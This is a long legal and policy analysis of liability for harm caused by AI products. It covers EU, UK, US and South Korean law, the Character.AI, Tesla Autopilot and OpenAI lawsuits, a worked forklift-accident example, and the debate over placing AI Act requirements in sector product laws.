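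Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That is a weak answer for victims, because the AI Act provides for fines and orders but gives an injured person no right to compensation.

The UK still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's 1985 directive. The Act covers goods, and it is unsettled whether that includes software supplied alone. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Victims of self-driving cars can claim more easily under a 2018 law, which makes the car's insurer pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

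### Product or service in US courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also includes things such as electricity when they are distributed and used in much the same way, and it excludes services. If a court decides that an app is a service, the injured person can't use strict liability and has to prove negligence. A company can also argue that the app's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

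Chatbots resemble both books and software, which strict liability may treat differently under a 1991 federal appeals court ruling. The case involved two people who became seriously ill from eating mushrooms they had identified with a reference book. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict liability didn't apply to the publisher. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

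Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son died by suicide as a result of his intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

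Another part of the ruling is more relevant to manufacturers. The judge let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the claim to continue, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The parties then settled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so no jury or appeals court decided either point.

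Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming its costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, and the court scheduled the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the sale goes through on those terms, the buyer would owe the remaining claimants nothing, and they would have to share the proceeds with the other creditors. This is a good practical argument for making component makers liable, since the firm that supplied the model is often much richer than the firm that sold the app.

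### The Tesla verdict

A car is clearly a product, so nobody had to settle that question after a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

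In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The verdict shows that a maker can be liable for its driver-assistance system even if the driver was plainly careless. The jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, McGee, and Florida law makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation.

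Under the EU directive, Tesla would instead have owed the whole amount, roughly $130 million on the jury's figures, because someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce a maker's liability to the victim. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The total would have been far lower in Europe, though, because courts there award much less for grief and pain and few allow punitive damages.

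In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

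Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one from June over a pedestrian's death (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*) and one from September over a car that hit a parked fire engine (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge in the fire-engine case had allowed the family to rely on Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot". Settlements pay individual families, but they leave few rulings for later courts to follow. Families are still bringing new cases. In Texas, one sued both Tesla and the driver after a car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

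### Suits against OpenAI and bills in Congress

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. California sued separately on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times). These cases are at an early stage. State attorneys general usually seek penalties and changes in conduct, so a win for the states might bring injured people little money directly, but the litigation could uncover documents that help them in their own cases.

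Private claimants are also suing. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A North Carolina couple brought a product liability suit against Google over its Gemini assistant on school laptops, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. They say the assistant coached their 13-year-old daughter in plotting suicide. The laptop is a product, but the alleged defect is in the assistant, so the court may have to decide whether the assistant is itself a product.

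Congress could set a national rule on who pays for harm caused by AI. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would instead shield developers from some claims if they disclosed enough about their models to the professionals who use them. Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber. Lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

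### One injured worker in the EU

Suppose the forklift maker sells a truck to a German warehouse in February 2027. The truck's detection system sends camera images to the developer's general-purpose model. The model fails to detect a worker crouching behind a pallet, and the truck drives into him and breaks his pelvis.

The worker generally can't sue his employer unless the employer caused the injury intentionally. Instead, Germany's statutory accident insurance covers his treatment and part of his lost earnings without proof of fault. The insurance doesn't pay for pain and suffering, so he has a reason to claim from the manufacturers. The insurer can also pursue them for what it has paid.

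His claim against the forklift maker is fairly strong. He has to prove that he was injured, that the truck was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The maker will argue that no detector finds everybody, so one miss doesn't make the truck defective. But courts must take into account that a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and a truck that drives into a person in its path looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court presumes a defect, the maker has to rebut that presumption, perhaps with evidence that the detector met a demanding test and that the pallet hid the worker almost completely.

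A court can help an injured person by ordering the manufacturer to disclose safety records that the Machinery Regulation reserves for the authorities. The preamble to the liability directive also treats the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach that can lead a court to presume the product defective.

A claim against the developer is harder to win, because the worker has to show that the model was itself defective and made the truck defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the truck's design or in the forklift maker's instructions to the developer, for instance if the maker relied on a general model for emergency braking with no second detector. Usage terms that forbid safety-critical uses don't bind the worker, but they are evidence of how much safety anyone could expect from the model. The worker still has good reason to sue both firms,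 because disclosure covers only evidence at a defendant's disposal, and the forklift maker may not have access to the developer's server logs.

The case changes slightly if the developer replaced the model a week before the accident and the new version was worse at detecting crouching people. If the update was within the forklift maker's control, the maker can't defend itself by arguing that the truck had no defect when it left the factory. The maker probably consented to the update if it had chosen the developer's general model name, which can switch to newer versions, instead of a dated version.

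### The same worker in the United States

In most US states, workers' compensation likewise pays the worker without proof of fault and generally bars a suit against the employer. He can still sue the forklift maker under strict liability, since a forklift is a product, but many states require him to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, such as a laser scanner that stops the truck for any solid object. He will need expensive experts, but broad pre-trial discovery lets him demand documents from the developer even if he doesn't sue it.

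To hold the developer strictly liable, the worker has to persuade the court that a model reached through an API is a product. He then has to show either that the model was defective, or that the developer substantially took part in integrating it into the forklift and the integration caused the defect. A developer that never spoke to the forklift maker could probably defeat the integration argument, but one whose engineers helped tune the detector would be closer to Google's position in the Garcia case. If strict liability fails, the worker has to prove negligence. Depending on the state, each firm may owe only its own percentage of the damages, so part of the worker's loss can go unpaid if the developer is not held liable.

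### Recovering the money from the model developer

If the worker collects full compensation from the forklift maker, the maker can try to recover the developer's share under national law. The directive bans excluding liability only toward the injured person. It also expressly lets a manufacturer agree by contract to give up its claim against a small software supplier. The largest model developers are not small suppliers, so whether they can rely on a similar clause depends on national law. Germany, for example, restricts unfair standard terms between businesses quite strictly. US courts usually enforce contractual limits on liability between companies, except for serious misconduct.

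Standard API terms commonly cap the developer's liability at the fees of the previous twelve months, and some make the customer cover claims that arise from the customer's own application. Suppose that the award is €600,000, that a court would put 60% of the responsibility on the forklift maker and 40% on the developer, and that the maker paid €40,000 in fees that year. If the contract is enforceable and caps only the developer's liability, the result depends on whom the worker collects from:

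| The worker collects from | Contract | Forklift maker bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift maker | No cap | €360,000 | €240,000 |
| Forklift maker | Capped at fees | €560,000 | €40,000 |
| Developer | Capped at fees | €360,000 | €240,000 |
| Developer | Customer covers all claims | €600,000 | €0 |

The forklift maker is therefore likely to bear most of the cost of a fault in a model it can't inspect. Reed Smith advises companies to review their supplier contracts on this point and to check their insurance. The insurance advice is timely because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A specialist that sells a finished detector is much more likely than a large model developer to accept liability for its product, and the forklift maker can ask to see the specialist's insurance certificate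 before signing.

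## One AI law or rules inside each product law

Manufacturers, unions, doctors and testing companies disagree about which law should contain the AI requirements for products. In July 2026 legislators left medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act will apply to them directly. They moved machinery to Section B, so the Commission has to write similar requirements into machinery law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. If that is right, the split is weak evidence of which approach suits which product.

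### The case for sector rules

Industry's main safety argument is that the risk of an AI system can't be separated from the product around it. MedTech Europe gives continuous glucose monitors as an example. An assessor who knows diabetes care can judge whether a reading that is slightly too high would lead a patient to inject a dangerous dose. A general AI assessor may only be able to judge how often such readings occur.

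Industry also expects overlapping laws to cost time and money. In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), the German medical technology association BVMed asks for device law to take precedence and for the Commission to add only those AI requirements that device law doesn't already cover. It warns that safe, established devices might otherwise disappear from the EU market.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. The technology industry association published it in April, while the European Parliament was trying to move all of Section A to Section B. Its best point is that the two laws use similar concepts differently. A device maker that updates its software has to ask whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and, separately, whether it is a "significant change" under device law, and the answers may differ.

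DIGITALEUROPE also contrasts the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, with device law, which accepts a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it. The two laws conflict less than this contrast suggests, because Article 9 of the AI Act also lets providers leave a remaining risk in place if they judge it acceptable.

The idea has some support outside industry. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation based on interviews and legal analysis, also recommended moving from Section A's approach towards Section B's.

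### The case for one law

Opponents of the move argue that product laws were not written for AI. According to DIGITALEUROPE's account of their case, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A had no AI-specific requirements. The exception is presumably the Machinery Regulation, which has rules on self-evolving behaviour. The TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE replies that these companies earn money from mandatory assessments. That is a reason to be careful with their forecast, but it doesn't affect the finding about what the laws contain.

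Health Action International argues that device law checks a product's safety and performance but doesn't fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. It adds that many risks arise in the hospital. The AI Act gives hospitals duties as deployers, whereas device law mainly binds manufacturers.

The German Medical Association (2026) asked legislators either to drop the proposed transfer of medical devices or to copy the AI Act's technical requirements and Article 26, which covers deployers, into device law. The second option suggests that the association could accept regulation under device law if it included all of these rules.

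CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026), which groups for consumers, doctors, pharmacists and hospitals signed in July, argues that the protection of fundamental rights has no basis in device law either. The loss of protection in practice is probably narrower than the campaigners suggest. If a scan reader works worse for some ethnic groups, it misses disease, which device law can treat as a safety problem. A separate system that rates forklift drivers' work would be high-risk under Annex III, so the AI Act would still cover it. However, workers would lose their right under the AI Act to know about high-risk AI in their machinery.

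Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, add that standards cannot replace legal duties, because a standard can only explain how to meet a requirement that already exists. They are right about machinery, since the Machinery Regulation doesn't yet have a data quality rule for a standard to explain. They also fear that legislators will narrow the definition of a safety component further, which could take AI braking out of the high-risk class. A narrower definition would weaken protection under either design, because both depend on it.

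### Whether duplication was shown or predicted

All claims about double assessment are predictions, because the AI Act's rules for products start in August 2028 and no manufacturer has yet had to meet both sets of requirements.

DIGITALEUROPE also contradicts itself in its prediction, first describing two separate conformity assessments that a maker cannot merge and later acknowledging that Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product assessment. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms that a single integrated procedure applies. The joint letter lists further simplifications, including one technical file, one declaration of conformity and one reporting channel for health-related incidents.

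A single procedure saves steps, but DIGITALEUROPE points out that the maker still has to meet two differently worded requirements on the same subject, such as risk management.

Published cost estimates don't measure this remaining overlap. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a firm with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Bonefeld-Dahl is the director general of DIGITALEUROPE. There are several problems with the figures:

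- The lower figure cites a 2021 study for the Commission. The largest item in that study was the cost of building a quality management system from nothing, which it put at €193,000 to €330,000. Device makers already have such a system.
- The upper figure cites a German AI Association study, which gives €300,000 for annual operation, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so the "initial" cost seems to include an annual one.
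- DIGITALEUROPE's total of €31 billion over five years covers 2.2 million manufacturers. A firm at the upper figures would pay €600,000 + 5 × €150,000 = €1.35 million, so the total corresponds to about 23,000 such firms, or 1% of manufacturers. It depends heavily on how many firms turn out to make high-risk AI, which nobody knows yet.

An earlier study of small firms, described by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, also applied a standard cost model to a modelled firm rather than using real accounts.

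These estimates cover the whole cost of complying with the AI Act, and most of that cost would remain if the Commission copied equivalent requirements into device law. DIGITALEUROPE expects costs to fall "dramatically" after a transfer, partly because more makers could then assess their own products. That part of the saving would come from less outside checking, which is hard to reconcile with DIGITALEUROPE's statement that it doesn't want to eliminate any conformity assessment.

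Bonefeld-Dahl's most concrete example is a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements for documentation, evidence on bias, security testing and monitoring. This shows that the requirements can deter useful products, but not that they duplicate other rules. A light barrier stops the machine for any object, while the camera would keep it running whenever the model classified the object as not a person. Evidence that the model recognises people of every size and posture seems reasonable to require, whether under the AI Act or product law.

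The camera case fits the legal scholar Raposo's criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) better than it fits the argument for sector rules. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk AI excessive in themselves and calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Notified bodies and AI work

DIGITALEUROPE, citing figures from Team-NB, reports that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. Gesundheit Österreich (2026), an Austrian public health institute, counted 53 such bodies in all, and the plans of the rest are unclear.

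The shortage does not seem to be of staff. In 2025, notified bodies cut their internal assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, and still had too many people for the work, according to Team-NB's annual survey (2026). Manufacturers were suspending applications while they waited for changes to device law, and Team-NB warns that some bodies may have to close. Applications for AI devices fell by about half, to 86 under the Medical Devices Regulation and 19 under the in vitro diagnostics regulation. Shared among 20 bodies, that is about five applications each, or about ten if demand recovered.

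The legal arrangements are further behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine member states had named both the authority that oversees the designation of notified bodies and a market surveillance authority. Team-NB thought designation procedures might start in early 2027, and expected bottlenecks. The interim power for existing notified bodies helps only until it runs out in January 2028.

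The European Union has also introduced designation codes that specify which product law a body works under and which type of AI technology it can assess. A body could presumably qualify to assess medical devices without qualifying for every kind of AI model inside them.

Moving devices to Section B would remove the need for this extra designation, but assessors would still need to understand machine learning. MedTech Europe concedes that not all notified bodies have the necessary skills.

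Direct application has a weakness here too. BSI (2026), a British standards and testing company, asked legislators to restore references in Article 43(3) so that notified bodies could assess the training, validation and test data of AI in Section A products. The AI Act adds most to product law on data quality, so its advantage would shrink a lot if outside assessors couldn't examine the data.

### How long a transfer takes

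Cars and aircraft have been in Section B since 2024, so they show what happens when a transfer has no deadline. Aviation is the more favourable case because its regulator started early. The EU Aviation Safety Agency published a roadmap for AI in February 2020 and its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal set out a general framework, which the agency planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. Legislators had to correct aviation law in July 2026 because the AI Act's original amendments had left out some of the articles under which the Commission makes detailed rules. Vehicle law does not yet include any of the AI Act's requirements.

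DIGITALEUROPE expected any extra delay from a wider transfer to be "negligible", and cited cars and aircraft as evidence that the sector approach is consistent with the AI Act. The record for cars and aircraft so far doesn't support either claim. But the TIC Council's estimate of five to ten years looks too long for machinery, because the Commission can amend the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, with a deadline in August 2028.

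MedTech Europe supports the sector approach but shares the concern that neither set of rules might clearly apply during a transition. It asked for specific AI requirements with clear dates, a position fairly close to the German Medical Association's. Both would have reason to object to the Commission's December 2025 proposal for devices, which sets no deadline for new AI rules.

### Three designs

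EU law now uses direct application, transfer into product law, and a power to switch off duties where a product law gives equivalent protection.

| | Direct application | Transfer into product law | Switching off duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices | Machinery, cars, aircraft | Section A products that the Commission selects |
| Who decides the AI requirements | Legislators, in the AI Act | The Commission, for each sector | Legislators, with exceptions by the Commission |
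| Date | August 2028 | August 2028 for machinery, none for cars and aircraft | Commission acts due by August 2027 |
| Duties of hospitals and employers under the AI Act | Apply | Fall away | Remain |
| Maker's claim on the model developer | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless the Commission limits it |

The Commission's power to switch off duties doesn't cover Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to remove a hospital's duties. It doesn't cover Article 43 either, which requires repeating the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission therefore can't use the power to resolve the conflict between "substantial modification" and "significant change", probably the best-documented overlap for device makers.

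If the Commission misses the 2027 deadline for switching off duties, manufacturers have to do some work twice, whereas missing the 2028 deadline for the machinery transfer leaves workers without the protection. This is a fairly strong reason to prefer switching off duties as the default, at least where a product law has few AI rules of its own. A transfer is easier to defend when the law lists what the Commission must carry over and sets a date, as the July amendments did for machinery.

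### Sector regulators in the UK, the US and South Korea

The UK has no general AI law. In 2023, its government set out five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge decisions, and left existing regulators to apply them. The law firm White & Case notes that businesses deal with regulators they already know, but that different regulators may interpret the principles differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute said in 2023 that no regulator fully covers some uses, such as recruitment.

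The US also relies mainly on existing agencies, with uneven results. The FDA reviews many AI devices before sale, while NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives and OSHA has none specifically for robots. A sector regulator may know the hazards of the products it oversees well, but it can act on them only if it has the legal power and enough staff.

South Korea has a general AI law but also relies on sector laws. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires firms that provide "high-impact" AI, including AI in medical devices and transport, to manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users and arrange human supervision. Under Article 34, a firm counts as having met these duties if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, as set out in a presidential decree.

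The Korean rule resembles the EU's power to switch off duties, but under it a firm's compliance with the other law is enough, whereas the EU Commission has to specify each exception first. This makes the Korean rule quicker and probably easier for manufacturers. It also puts less pressure on firms, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

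### A model that crosses every sector

Suppose a developer's general-purpose model often fails to notice partly hidden objects. A forklift using the model misses a worker behind a pallet, a car misses a child behind a parked bus, and a scan reader misses a nodule behind a rib. With sector rules alone, three authorities each receive a few reports about a different product, and none may realise that the cause is the same.

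In the EU, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply whichever section the finished product is in, so the AI Office can at least question the developer. Industry hasn't asked to change this. DIGITALEUROPE describes the AI Office's cross-sector role as mainly about these models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, because no UK law requires them to take part. South Korea's law puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law.

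Bonefeld-Dahl fears that the EU's rules on models will end up covering ordinary software. Employees of a large car company use an internal AI platform to create about 300 new apps a week, and the article suggests that each could count as a new generative AI model needing its own documentation. This looks mistaken, because building an app on a model doesn't create a new model.

Splitting the requirements by sector could also move duplication from manufacturers to model developers. If machinery, vehicle and medical device law each defined good training data differently, a developer would receive three different requests about the same data. It might well refuse all three, since each manufacturer is a small customer. With a common definition, it would prepare one set of documents. But a common law can't set one acceptable miss rate for both a forklift that detects people and software that reads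 medical scans, because a doctor may catch the software's mistake, while a worker the forklift fails to detect has no such backup.
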